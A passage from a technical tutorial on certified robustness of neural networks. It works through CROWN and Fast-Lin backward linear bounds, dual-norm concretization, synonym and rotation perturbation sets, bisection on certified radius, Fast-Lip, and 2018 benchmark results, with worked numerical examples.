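3. The second layer's bounds determine its lines, and a backward pass from the third layer can use the lines of both earlier layers.

This continues up to the last hidden layer, and the final pass starts from the margin row. Each set of intermediate bounds is sound because the lines below it are sound, so the induction assumption holds at every stage.

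If one layer's bounds are too wide, its lines lie further from the activation function, which usually widens the bounds in the next layer. If a programming mistake makes the bounds too narrow, the proof no longer applies, and the final bound may be wrong.

### The example network at radius 2

The following calculation applies every step to the example network. The input set is again the square with $x_1\in[-2,2]$ and $x_2\in[-1,3]$, and every unstable neuron has lower slope 0. A linear function on this square reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so each coordinate can be set to one end of its interval according to the sign of its coefficient.

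In the first layer, $z_1=2x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=-3x_1+4x_2$ have the same intervals as under IBP, $[-5,7]$ and $[-10,18]$, so their lines are

$$0\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\le\tfrac{7}{12}(z_1+5),\qquad 0\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\le\tfrac{9}{14}(z_2+10).$$

Bounding the second layer takes four one-step backward passes. The lower bound on $y_1=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ uses the lower line of $z_1$, which is zero, because the coefficient 4 is positive, and the upper line of $z_2$ because the coefficient $-2$ is negative. The upper bound uses the upper line of $z_1$ and the lower line of $z_2$. Both coefficients of $y_2=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ are positive, so its lower bound uses both lower lines and its upper bound uses both upper lines.

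| Bound | Linear function of $z$ | Linear function of $x$ | Corner | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$, lower | $-\tfrac97(z_2+10)$ | $\tfrac{27}{7}x_1-\tfrac{36}{7}x_2-\tfrac{90}{7}$ | $(-2,3)$ | $-36$ |
| $y_1$, upper | $\tfrac73(z_1+5)$ | $\tfrac{14}{3}x_1+\tfrac73x_2+\tfrac{35}{3}$ | $(2,3)$ | 28 |
| $y_2$, lower | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| $y_2$, upper | $\tfrac76(z_1+5)+\tfrac{9}{14}(z_2+10)$ | $\tfrac{17}{42}x_1+\tfrac{157}{42}x_2+\tfrac{515}{42}$ | $(2,3)$ | 24.29 |

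So $y_1\in[-36,28]$ is unstable. Its lower line is 0 and its upper line is $\tfrac{28}{64}(y_1+36)=\tfrac{7}{16}(y_1+36)$. Because $y_2\in[0,24.29]$ is always on, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)=y_2$.

The final pass for the lower bound starts from $f=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, with coefficients $g_2=(-2,1)$. The negative coefficient selects the upper line of $y_1$:

$$f\ \ge\ -2\cdot\tfrac{7}{16}(y_1+36)+y_2\ =\ -0.875\,y_1+y_2-31.5.$$

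Multiplying the row $(-0.875,\,1)$ by $W_2$ gives the coefficients on the first layer's outputs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ the result is $-0.875\cdot4+2=-1.5$, and for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ it is $-0.875\cdot(-2)+1=2.75$. So

$$f\ \ge\ -1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+2.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)-31.5.$$

The coefficient $-1.5$ selects the upper line of $z_1$, and 2.75 selects the lower line of $z_2$, which is zero:

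$$f\ \ge\ -1.5\cdot\tfrac{7}{12}(z_1+5)-31.5\ =\ -0.875\,z_1-35.875.$$

Substituting $z_1=2x_1+x_2$ gives the linear lower bound on the whole network,

$$f(x)\ \ge\ -1.75\,x_1-0.875\,x_2-35.875.$$

Its minimum over the square is at $(2,3)$, where it equals $-3.5-2.625-35.875=-42$.

For the upper bound, $y_1$ is replaced by its lower line, which is zero, because its coefficient is $-2$. This leaves $f\le y_2$. The rest of the pass repeats the calculation of the upper bound on $y_2$, so the output is at most 24.29.

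| Method | Output range at radius 2 |
|---|---|
| IBP | $[-56,\,32]$ |
| Backward linear bounds, lower slopes 0 | $[-42,\,24.29]$ |
| Exact | $[-33,\,18.86]$ |

The exact maximum, $132/7$, occurs at $(6/7,\,3)$.

The backward pass improves on IBP because it lets opposing effects cancel. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ lowers the output through $y_1$ and raises it through $y_2$. The backward pass adds these effects, $-3.5$ and $2$, before choosing a linear bound for the ReLU, while IBP bounds $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently. Li and colleagues attribute the tighter bounds to backward propagation preserving these linear dependencies.

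Because of the same cancellation, bounding the margin as a single row can give a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the correct class's score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$ and the rival's is $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$. Separate backward passes with the same lines give a lower bound of 0 on the first score and an upper bound of 56 on the second, so the margin is at least $-56$. A backward pass on the single margin row raises this lower bound to $-42$. The difference of 14 is the value of the term $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ at $z_1=7$, which the separate lower bound on the correct class's score replaces with zero.

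### Where the looseness enters

At the corner $(2,3)$, where the linear bound reaches $-42$, the network's actual output is $-12$. Two replacements account for this gap of 30:

- The true value of $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ there is 16, but its upper line gives 22.75. With a coefficient of $-2$, this costs 13.5.
- The true value of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is 6, but its lower line gives 0. With a coefficient of 2.75, this costs 16.5.

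The upper line for $z_1$ costs nothing at this corner because it meets the ReLU at $z_1=7$.

The final bound is less affected because the network reaches its true minimum at a different input, $(2,1.5)$. The output there is $-33$, and the linear bound is about $-40.69$. The upper line for $y_1$ accounts for 6.75 of this difference and the upper line for $z_1$ for 0.94. The lower line for $z_2$ is exact at this point. The linear bound reaches its own minimum at $(2,3)$, where it is another 1.31 lower, so the total gap is 9.

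Much of the gap comes from the intermediate upper bound on $y_1$. The true maximum is 22, but the backward pass gives 28, the same as IBP. Because the lower slope for $z_2$ is 0, the pass drops the term $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, so this term can't cancel with the others. If the interval for $y_1$ were $[-36,22]$, its upper line would be lower and the output bound would rise from $-42$ to about $-34.55$.

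The slopes matter even more than the intermediate bounds here. The adaptive slope would be 1 for both $z_1$ and $z_2$, since $7>5$ and $18>10$. The same procedure would then give $y_1\in[-40,38.67]$ and $y_2\in[-8,24.29]$. The output's lower bound would be $-78$, which is looser than IBP's $-56$, so linear bounds do not always improve on intervals. Most of the looseness comes from using $z_2$ itself as the lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. At $(2,-1)$ this line falls to $-10$, although a ReLU can never be negative, and a coefficient of about 2.97 multiplies the error.

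### One coefficient matrix or two

Fast-Lin and CROWN use the same recursion with different lines. Fast-Lin's two lines are parallel, so in Theorem 3.5 of Weng and colleagues the slope at a neuron is the same whatever the sign of its coefficient, and a single diagonal matrix $D_k$ holds all the slopes of a layer. It contains $u/(u-l)$ for unstable neurons, 1 for neurons that are always on and 0 for neurons that are always off. Starting from $A_{m-1}=W_mD_{m-1}$, the coefficients follow

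$$A_{k-1}=A_k\,W_k\,D_{k-1},$$

with the identity matrix as $D_0$. Both output bounds therefore use the same final matrix $A_0$. The signs still determine which neurons contribute the intercept of their upper line to which bound.

In Theorem 3.2 of Zhang and colleagues, the slopes depend on the signs. The theorem therefore has one set of coefficient matrices for the upper bound, $\Lambda^{(k)}$, and another for the lower bound, $\Omega^{(k)}$. Its lower bound on output $j$ is

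$$f^L_j(x)=\Omega^{(0)}_{j,:}\,x+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Omega^{(k)}_{j,:}\big(b^{(k)}+\Theta^{(k)}_{:,j}\big),$$

where $\Theta^{(k)}$ contains the offsets of the chosen lines, written as $\alpha(y+\beta)$. For a hidden layer, a row of $\Omega^{(k)}$ is the same as $g_k\odot s_k$ in the recursion above, and the sum is the constant $d_0$ written out. If every pair of lines is parallel, $\Lambda^{(0)}$ and $\Omega^{(0)}$ coincide and the theorem reduces to Fast-Lin. With different slopes, they generally do not.

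The neuron $y_1$ of the example shows the difference. With parallel lines, its upper and lower bounds both have the coefficients $(8.52,\,-2.81)$ on $(x_1,x_2)$, and the two functions are 24.5 apart at every input. With lower slopes of 0, the upper bound has coefficients $(4.67,\,2.33)$ and the lower bound has $(3.86,\,-5.14)$, so the distance between them varies from 15.4 at one corner of the square to 48.6 at another. The interval depends only on the highest point of the upper function and the lowest point of the lower one, so the wider gap does not loosen it here. Parallel lines give $[-38.3,\,31.5]$, and lower slopes of 0 give the tighter $[-36,\,28]$.

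### The cost of the backward passes

Take a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, including $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. To bound all the neurons in layer $k$ at once, the algorithm starts from the $n\times n$ matrix $W_k$ and multiplies it back through the $k-1$ earlier weight matrices. Each product of two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Choosing the lines and scaling by their slopes takes only about $n^2$, which is negligible in comparison. Bounding every layer in turn therefore takes

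$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}(k-1)\,n^3=\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,n^3=O(m^2n^3)$$

multiplications, the cost that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. Separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds can double the work, but they do not change how it grows.

Fast-Lin's slopes don't depend on the row being propagated, so Weng and colleagues save work by storing the matrix products from one layer and reusing them for the next. In CROWN, a new row can have different signs and therefore different slopes, so the old products can't be reused.

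Almost all of this computation goes into the intermediate bounds. Once they are known, the final pass for one margin propagates a single row, which takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer. In a network with 1,024 inputs and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the six hidden layers require 15 matrix products of about a billion multiplications each, or twice as many products with separate upper and lower coefficients. The final row requires six products of about a million multiplications each. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the growth in computation with the square of the number of layers as the reason CROWN is hard to scale to large networks. Faster variants therefore use less computation for the intermediate bounds and keep the full backward pass for the output.

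## Turning a linear bound into a number for a set of inputs

The verifier turns the linear lower bound $w\cdot x+b$ from the backward pass into a guaranteed number by minimizing it over the input set, a step called concretization. For an upper bound, it maximizes the upper linear function. The intermediate bounds also come from concretization, so the shape of the input set affects the bounds at every layer.

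### Balls and the dual norm

For a ball, write $x=x_0+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. Then $w\cdot x+b=w\cdot x_0+b+w\cdot\delta$, and only the last term varies. Hölder's inequality limits how far it can fall:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

So every input in the ball satisfies

$$w\cdot x+b\ \ge\ w\cdot x_0+b-\epsilon\,\|w\|_q.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The right side is the exact minimum, because some perturbation always reaches it. For $1<p<\infty$ and $w\ne0$, it is

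$$\delta_i=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}}.$$

Since $(q-1)p=q$, this perturbation has $\ell_p$ norm $\epsilon$, and $w\cdot\delta=-\epsilon\|w\|_q$. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula by rescaling the ball to radius 1 and defining the dual norm as the largest value of $w\cdot y$ over that ball.

| Ball | Dual norm of $w$ | Perturbation that reaches the minimum |
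|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | Every coordinate moves by $\epsilon$, against the sign of its coefficient |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ | The input moves a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction $-w$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\max_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | The coordinate with the largest coefficient takes the whole change |

In the example network, the lower linear bound was $-1.75x_1-0.875x_2-35.875$, which equals $-36.75$ at the centre $(0,1)$. Its minimum over the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2 is $-36.75-2\cdot2.625=-42$, the same value found earlier by checking corners. For the $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius, the minimum is $-36.75-2\cdot1.957\approx-40.66$. For the $\ell_1$ ball, it is $-36.75-2\cdot1.75=-40.25$, reached at $(2,1)$.

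Reusing the linear function in this way is sound. For equal radii, the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The lines around each ReLU are valid for every value its neuron takes on the square, and therefore for the values it takes on any subset of the square.

The reused lines are wider apart than they need to be, however. On the $\ell_1$ ball, $z_1$ stays in $[-3,5]$ instead of $[-5,7]$, and $z_2$ in $[-4,12]$ instead of $[-10,18]$. Repeating the whole calculation, again with lower slopes of 0, gives much better results:

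| Ball of radius 2 | Lines from the square | Lines recomputed for the ball | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $-42$ | $-42$ | $-33$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $-40.66$ | $-32.83$ | $-32.12$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $-40.25$ | $-30$ | $-30$ |

Changing only the last step gains less than 2 points on the $\ell_1$ ball, while recomputing the lines gains 12 points and makes the bound exact.

### Boxes and valid pixel values

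Inputs often have a separate range for each coordinate. A controller may receive an angle and a speed in different units, for example. If $x_i$ lies in $[\ell_i,u_i]$, the minimum is again at a corner:

$$\min_x\,(w\cdot x+b)=\sum_{w_i\ge0}w_i\,\ell_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,u_i+b.$$

Li and colleagues give this formula for alpha-beta-CROWN. With equal ranges around $x_0$ it reduces to the $\ell_\infty$ case.

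Images need such boxes because pixel values have limits. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.05 that may change by up to 0.1 has the range $[0,0.15]$, not $[-0.05,0.15]$. Leaving out this clipping is sound, because the unclipped set contains the clipped one, but it may loosen the bound. Suppose $x_2$ in the example cannot exceed 2. The old linear function then has a minimum of $-41.125$, and recomputing the lines for the smaller box raises the bound to $-36$.

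For $\ell_1$ balls, clipping can matter more. On a small digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues searched over $\epsilon$ and certified average radii of about 0.025 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.50 for $\ell_2$ and 3.02 for $\ell_1$ against the second most likely class. The $\ell_1$ formula puts the whole change into one pixel, and 3.02 is about three times the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. A clipped version would change the pixel with the largest coefficient until it reaches its limit, then continue with the next largest until the total change reaches $\epsilon$. This gives the exact minimum over the intersection of the $\ell_1$ ball and the box, but requires sorting the coefficients.

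### Replacing words with synonyms

The input set can also be finite. A language model represents each word as a vector, its embedding, so replacing one word with another changes the vector in a discrete step. Xu and colleagues consider all sentences made by replacing at most $\delta$ words of a given sentence with synonyms from a fixed list for each word. To build the lists, they take each word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space that keeps synonyms close together and antonyms apart, then filter them with a language model. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has about 10 billion variants with exactly six replacements.

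The linear bound makes it unnecessary to list them. It has the form $b+\sum_t w_t\cdot e(\hat w_t)$, where $e(\hat w_t)$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$ and $w_t$ contains the coefficients for that position. Each word adds its own term, and only the limit on replacements connects the positions. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues therefore uses dynamic programming. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest value of the constant plus the first $i$ terms when exactly $j$ of those words have changed. The $i$-th word either stays or changes, so

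$$g_{i,j}=\min\big(g_{i-1,j}+\text{term of the original word},\ \ g_{i-1,j-1}+\text{lowest term among its synonyms}\big).$$

The bound is the smallest of $g_{n,0},\dots,g_{n,\delta}$ for a sentence of $n$ words.

Take the sentence "truly good film", at most two replacements, and a constant of $-0.5$. Suppose the linear bound has these terms:

| Word | Original term | Lowest synonym term | $g_{i,0}$ | $g_{i,1}$ | $g_{i,2}$ |
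|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | $-0.3$ | – |
| good | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| film | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

In the second row, for instance, $g_{2,1}$ is the smaller of $-0.3+2.0$ (only "truly" has changed) and $0.0+0.9$ (only "good" has changed). The last row gives a bound of 0.9, reached by replacing "truly" and "good". Since this bound is positive, no allowed rewording changes the prediction. Because the terms add up, we can also get the same number by sorting the possible reductions (1.1 for "good", 0.3 for "truly", none for "film") and subtracting the $\delta$ largest from the value with no words replaced.

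Xu and colleagues tested this on a Transformer that classifies sentences as positive or negative. With ordinary training, it classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly. Linear bounds certified 65.0% of all test sentences against one replacement and 38.7% against six, while IBP certified 0.6% in both cases. IBP gives each word an interval that covers all its synonyms, so its bounds do not depend on the limit on how many words change. On an LSTM, a recurrent network, with ordinary training, linear bounds certified no sentences. Training the Transformer for robustness raised the certified share at six replacements to about 77%.

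### Brightness and rotation

Making a picture lighter changes every pixel, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball that contains the lighter picture also contains a huge number of speckled ones. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, avoid this by placing the transformation in front of the network as additional layers. The picture becomes a constant, and the input is now the amount of change. For brightness $\epsilon_b$ and contrast $\epsilon_c$, a pixel $x_i$ becomes

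$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i-1),\qquad v_i=(1+\epsilon_c)\,x_i+\epsilon_b.$$

The two ReLUs clip the result to $[0,1]$, and $v_i$ is linear in $\epsilon_b$ and $\epsilon_c$. CROWN can therefore process the combined network like any other, with two inputs instead of one per pixel.

The example network shows how much this can help. Let both coordinates of $(0,1)$ shift by the same amount $t$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5, without clipping. Then $z_1=3t+1$ and $z_2=t+4$, so $z_2$ is always on. The backward pass with lower slopes of 0 gives

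$$f\ \ge\ 1.4\,t+3.8\ \ge\ 3.1,$$

close to the true minimum of 3.5. No method can certify the square of radius 0.5, because it contains the adversarial example $(0.5,0.5)$ found earlier. That point darkens one coordinate and lightens the other, which no brightness change can do.

Mohapatra and colleagues treat hue, saturation and lightness in the same way, since ReLUs can express these colour formulas too. The ranges they certified were two to three orders of magnitude larger than those obtained by converting the change into an $\ell_p$ ball in pixel space. Shifts by whole pixels need no relaxation because a program can try all of them. Rotation angles are continuous, so even testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees could miss an adversarial one.

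Rotation is harder to bound than brightness. The value of a rotated pixel depends on the sine and cosine of the angle $\theta$, followed by interpolation between the original pixels. Relaxing each of these operations separately often gives loose bounds, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, point out. Their method, Super-DeepG, follows an earlier one called DeepG and encloses each pixel's value directly between two linear functions of $\theta$. For the lower one, it works in three steps:

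1. It computes the pixel at a number of sampled angles and fits a line below these values.
2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with $\theta$.
3. It shifts the line down far enough to be valid between the samples as well.

On an interval of width $h$, the gap is at least its value at the midpoint minus $Lh/2$. If the gap is 0.02 at the midpoint of a two-degree interval and changes by at most 0.03 per degree, it could fall to $-0.01$, so the line has to move down by 0.01. Dividing the interval makes the correction smaller.

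The backward pass can then continue through the pixels as it does through a layer of neurons. This produces a linear function of $\theta$ alone, whose minimum is at one end of the interval. Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that suit graphics processors, which made it up to 526 times faster. It runs as a custom operation in auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues' software library.

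Other recent work covers more transformations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives linear pixel bounds for homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface distorts when the camera moves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers camera images in which several objects undergo several transformations at once.

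### Polytopes

A polytope is a bounded set defined by linear inequalities. Minimizing a linear function over it is a linear program, which generally has no closed-form solution. Solving one such program for the output is usually practical, but each hidden neuron needs two more for its intermediate bounds. If the corners are known, the verifier can instead evaluate the function at each corner and take the smallest value, because a linear function always has a minimum at a corner. Li and colleagues do this for a controller's permitted actions. However, the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, and a box with $n$ coordinates has $2^n$ corners.

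Enclosing the polytope in a box takes less computation than using the polytope itself. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) compares the two approaches for constraints that arise during verification. Its "relaxed clipping" uses the tightest box around the permitted region, and its "complete clipping" uses the region itself.

Suppose we add the constraint $x_1+x_2\le3$ to the square of radius 2. The tightest box around the remaining region is still the whole square, so relaxed clipping leaves the bound at $-42$. Over the remaining region itself, the linear function has a minimum of $-40.25$, at $(2,1)$.

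Duality gives the same number without a general solver. For any $\lambda\ge0$, the term $\lambda(x_1+x_2-3)$ is at most zero on the permitted region, so adding it to the linear function gives another valid lower bound. We can minimize this bound over the square with the box formula. With $\lambda=0.875$, the coefficient of $x_2$ is zero and the minimum is $-40.25$. Every $\lambda\ge0$ gives a sound bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one, so we can stop searching for the best value at any time.

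### Regions of states in control

Stability proofs for neural controllers often concern a region of states of the form $V(x)<\rho$, where $V$ is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that has to fall as the system moves. Such regions are usually curved, and alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes. A proof over a surrounding box may fail even when the stability condition holds throughout the region. Li and colleagues therefore change the property so that the verifier has to prove, for every state in the box, that either $V(x)\ge\rho$ or the stability condition holds. States outside the region satisfy the first alternative.

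Verifiers also use boxes to predict which states a system can reach. From a box of current states, the verifier bounds each coordinate of the next state, and these bounds form the box for the following step. Each new box discards the relations between coordinates. If the system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and ten such steps enlarge the area about a thousandfold.

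*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this loss by carrying linear bounds across several time steps, in terms of the initial state and the disturbances at each step. Its tool, CLIPPER, starts with the boxes and uses this tighter calculation where they fail. It was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural controllers. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose requirements hold, and it computed the reachable states for the other four. It still reports each set of reachable states as a box, and Akinwande et al. think this is probably why it was slower on problems with rotating motion. It took 79 seconds on a unicycle model, compared with 13 for CORA, a tool that represents sets as zonotopes (polytopes that can tilt with the motion).

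## Finding the largest certified radius with Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN

The bounds so far apply to a ball of a given radius $\epsilon$. Fast-Lin and CROWN try different values of $\epsilon$ to find the certified radius, which is the largest value for which the proof succeeds. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published with Fast-Lin, derives a radius from a bound on the network's gradient.

### Bisection on the radius

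The search repeats three steps:

1. Choose a radius $\epsilon$.
2. Compute all intermediate bounds for the ball of that radius, then run the backward pass on the margin row.
3. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, try a larger radius. Otherwise try a smaller one.

Once the search has one radius that passes and one that fails, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them, halving the gap each time. An attack can supply the first failing radius.

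For the example network, the adversarial example at $(0.5,0.5)$ rules out $\epsilon=0.5$. The search with CROWN then runs as follows:

| $\epsilon$ tested | Lower bound on the margin | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.75 | certified | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | $-1.64$ | inconclusive | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 1.19 | certified | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0.3438 | $-0.16$ | inconclusive | 0.3125 to 0.3438 |
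| 0.3281 | 0.55 | certified | 0.3281 to 0.3438 |
| 0.3359 | 0.21 | certified | 0.3359 to 0.3438 |

Further steps converge to about 0.340. The exact robustness radius is $14/41$, about 0.341, while IBP certifies only up to about 0.215. Up to $\epsilon=1/3$, only $y_1$ can be unstable, and just below that radius CROWN's bound equals the true minimum margin. Beyond $1/3$, $z_1$ also becomes unstable, and the upper line that relaxes it makes CROWN's radius about 0.001 smaller than the exact one.

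With several rival classes, the certified radius for the prediction is the smallest of the radii certified against each rival. The intermediate bounds don't depend on the rival, so a verifier can compute them once for a given $\epsilon$ and reuse them for every margin row.

### Why the search needs new bounds at every step

The concretization formula, $w\cdot x_0+b-\epsilon\|w\|_q$, is not linear in $\epsilon$, because $w$ and $b$ also depend on $\epsilon$, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A larger ball widens the intermediate bounds, which changes the lines around the activations and therefore the coefficients. We therefore can't solve for the radius directly.

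In the example, the bound is $6-7\epsilon$ for $\epsilon\le2/9$, because every neuron is then always on or always off. Extending this formula to larger $\epsilon$ would give a radius of $6/7$, or about 0.857, far beyond the true limit. At $\epsilon=2/9$, $y_1$ becomes unstable, and for $\epsilon$ from about 0.24 to $1/3$ the bound is $14-41\epsilon$.

Reusing the lines from a larger ball is sound but can be useless. The linear function computed earlier for radius 2 equals $-36.75$ at the centre, where the true margin is 6, so it cannot certify any ball.

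Bisection only determines which radii to test, so any radius that passes is a valid certificate regardless of earlier steps. Passing the test at a radius is a complete proof for the ball of that radius and for every smaller ball inside it.

However, the search does not always find the largest radius that would pass. Suppose the margin is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)+1$, and $v$ has intermediate bounds $[-5,5]$ at one radius and $[-6,5.5]$ at a larger one. The adaptive slope is 1 for the first interval, so the lower bound on the margin is $-4$. For the second interval the slope is 0 and the bound is 1, so the larger ball passes even though the smaller one fails. After a failure at the smaller radius, the search tries only radii below it, so it may return a smaller certificate than the method could give, but never an invalid one.

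### Fast-Lip: from a gradient bound to a radius

If the margin falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before the input has moved a distance of $g(x_0)/L$, where $g(x_0)$ is the margin at the original input. This $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, and it is local if it only has to hold within a given ball. Any upper limit on the size of the gradient in the ball will do:

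$$L\ \ge\ \max_{x\in B_p(x_0,\epsilon)}\|\nabla g(x)\|_q,\qquad r=\min\Big(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\ \epsilon\Big).$$

Here $q$ is the dual exponent from the previous section, and $r$ is the certified radius. The minimum with $\epsilon$ is necessary because $L$ bounds the gradient only inside the ball. CLEVER uses the same ratio but estimates $L$ from sampled gradients, which may miss the steepest point. Fast-Lip computes an $L$ that is guaranteed to be large enough.

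It starts by running Fast-Lin at radius $\epsilon$ to find out which neurons are always on, always off or unstable. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of matrices,

$$\nabla g=\bar w\,\Lambda_{m-1}W_{m-1}\cdots\Lambda_1W_1,$$

where $\bar w$ is the margin row of the last layer and each $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For an unstable neuron the entry could be either. Trying every combination would take exponential time, so Weng and colleagues bound each component of the gradient separately.

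With one hidden layer, component $k$ is a sum of terms $\bar w_i\lambda_iW_{1,ik}$, one for each neuron $i$. The always-on neurons contribute a constant. For the upper bound, Fast-Lip switches on the unstable neurons whose terms are positive, and for the lower bound, it switches on those whose terms are negative.

In deeper networks, Fast-Lip keeps an interval $[L_{ik},U_{ik}]$ for the derivative of every neuron $i$ with respect to every input coordinate $k$. An always-on ReLU leaves this interval unchanged, an always-off one replaces it with zero, and an unstable one extends it to include zero. The next weight matrix combines the intervals as in IBP. The calculation can also run from the output to the input, which is usually faster because it propagates one row for the margin instead of a column for each pixel.

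Finally, Fast-Lip takes the largest absolute value each component can have, computes the $q$-norm of the resulting vector, and divides the margin by it.

Consider the example network at a radius between $2/9$ and $1/3$, where only $y_1$ is unstable. The derivatives of $y_1$ with respect to $(x_1,x_2)$ are $(14,-4)$, and those of $y_2$ are $(1,6)$. After the unstable ReLU, the derivatives of $y_1$ lie in $[0,14]$ and $[-4,0]$. Multiplying by the output weight $-2$ and adding the derivatives of $y_2$ gives

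$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\in[-27,1],\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\in[6,14].$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $q=1$, so $L=27+14=41$ and the certified radius is $6/41$, about 0.146. A smaller ball gives a larger certified radius. At $\epsilon=2/9$, the gradient is $(1,6)$ throughout the ball, so $L=7$ and $g(x_0)/L=6/7$, about 0.857. The certified radius can't exceed $\epsilon$, so it is $2/9$, about 0.222, which is the best that Fast-Lip can achieve here. Shrinking the ball can reduce $L$ but also lowers this cap, and bisection on $\epsilon$ can search for the best compromise.

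The method falls short of CROWN's 0.340 because it assumes the steepest possible descent all the way from the centre, although the network is much flatter near $(0,1)$.

### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip on fully connected networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They write $m\times[n]$ for a network with $m$ layers and $n$ neurons in each hidden layer. Each result is an average over 100 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. The search took at most 15 steps, and every method ran on a single CPU core.

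Most of the published comparisons use one randomly chosen rival class per image. The resulting radius guarantees only that the prediction will not change to that class, so it tends to be larger than the radius certified against all rival classes. On the $3\times[1024]$ network, Fast-Lin's average $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.0222 against a random rival, 0.0183 against the second most likely class, and 0.0181 against all nine rivals.

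Reluplex could compute the exact distortion for two tiny MNIST networks, so we can see how close the certified radii came to it. The table gives $\ell_\infty$ results for randomly chosen rival classes.

| Method | $2\times[20]$: radius | Time per image | $3\times[20]$: radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 0.0270 | 5.5 ms | 0.0142 | 5.2 ms |
| Fast-Lin | 0.0309 | 3.3 ms | 0.0229 | 6.1 ms |
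| Full linear program | 0.0319 | 1.9 s | 0.0246 | 7.2 s |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0777 | 38 s | 0.0682 | 11.6 hours |
| Best attack | 0.0806 | not given | 0.0811 | not given |

The full linear program keeps all the linear constraints on each ReLU, instead of just one lower line, and solves for the best bound at every neuron. On the smaller network this raised the radius by only 3%, while the exact radius was 2.5 times as large as Fast-Lin's. So in this case most of the gap comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, which the linear program also does, and little comes from the choice of lines.

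On the larger $2\times[1024]$ network, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0308 in 156 milliseconds. A linear program that used Fast-Lin's intermediate bounds certified 0.0339 in 20.8 seconds. For networks of $4\times[1024]$ and larger, the linear programs were too slow to run.

### Where Fast-Lip did better, and what followed it

Fast-Lip's best results were for $\ell_1$ balls on two-layer networks, where it certified larger radii than the linear programs. Its disadvantage grew quickly with depth.

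| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST $2\times[20]$ | $\ell_1$ | 3.93 | 4.86 |
| MNIST $2\times[1024]$ | $\ell_1$ | 3.88 | 5.10 |
| MNIST $3\times[1024]$ | $\ell_1$ | 2.60 | 2.26 |
| MNIST $2\times[1024]$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0308 | 0.0251 |
| MNIST $4\times[1024]$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00823 | 0.00264 |
| CIFAR-10 $7\times[1024]$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00134 | 0.00008 |

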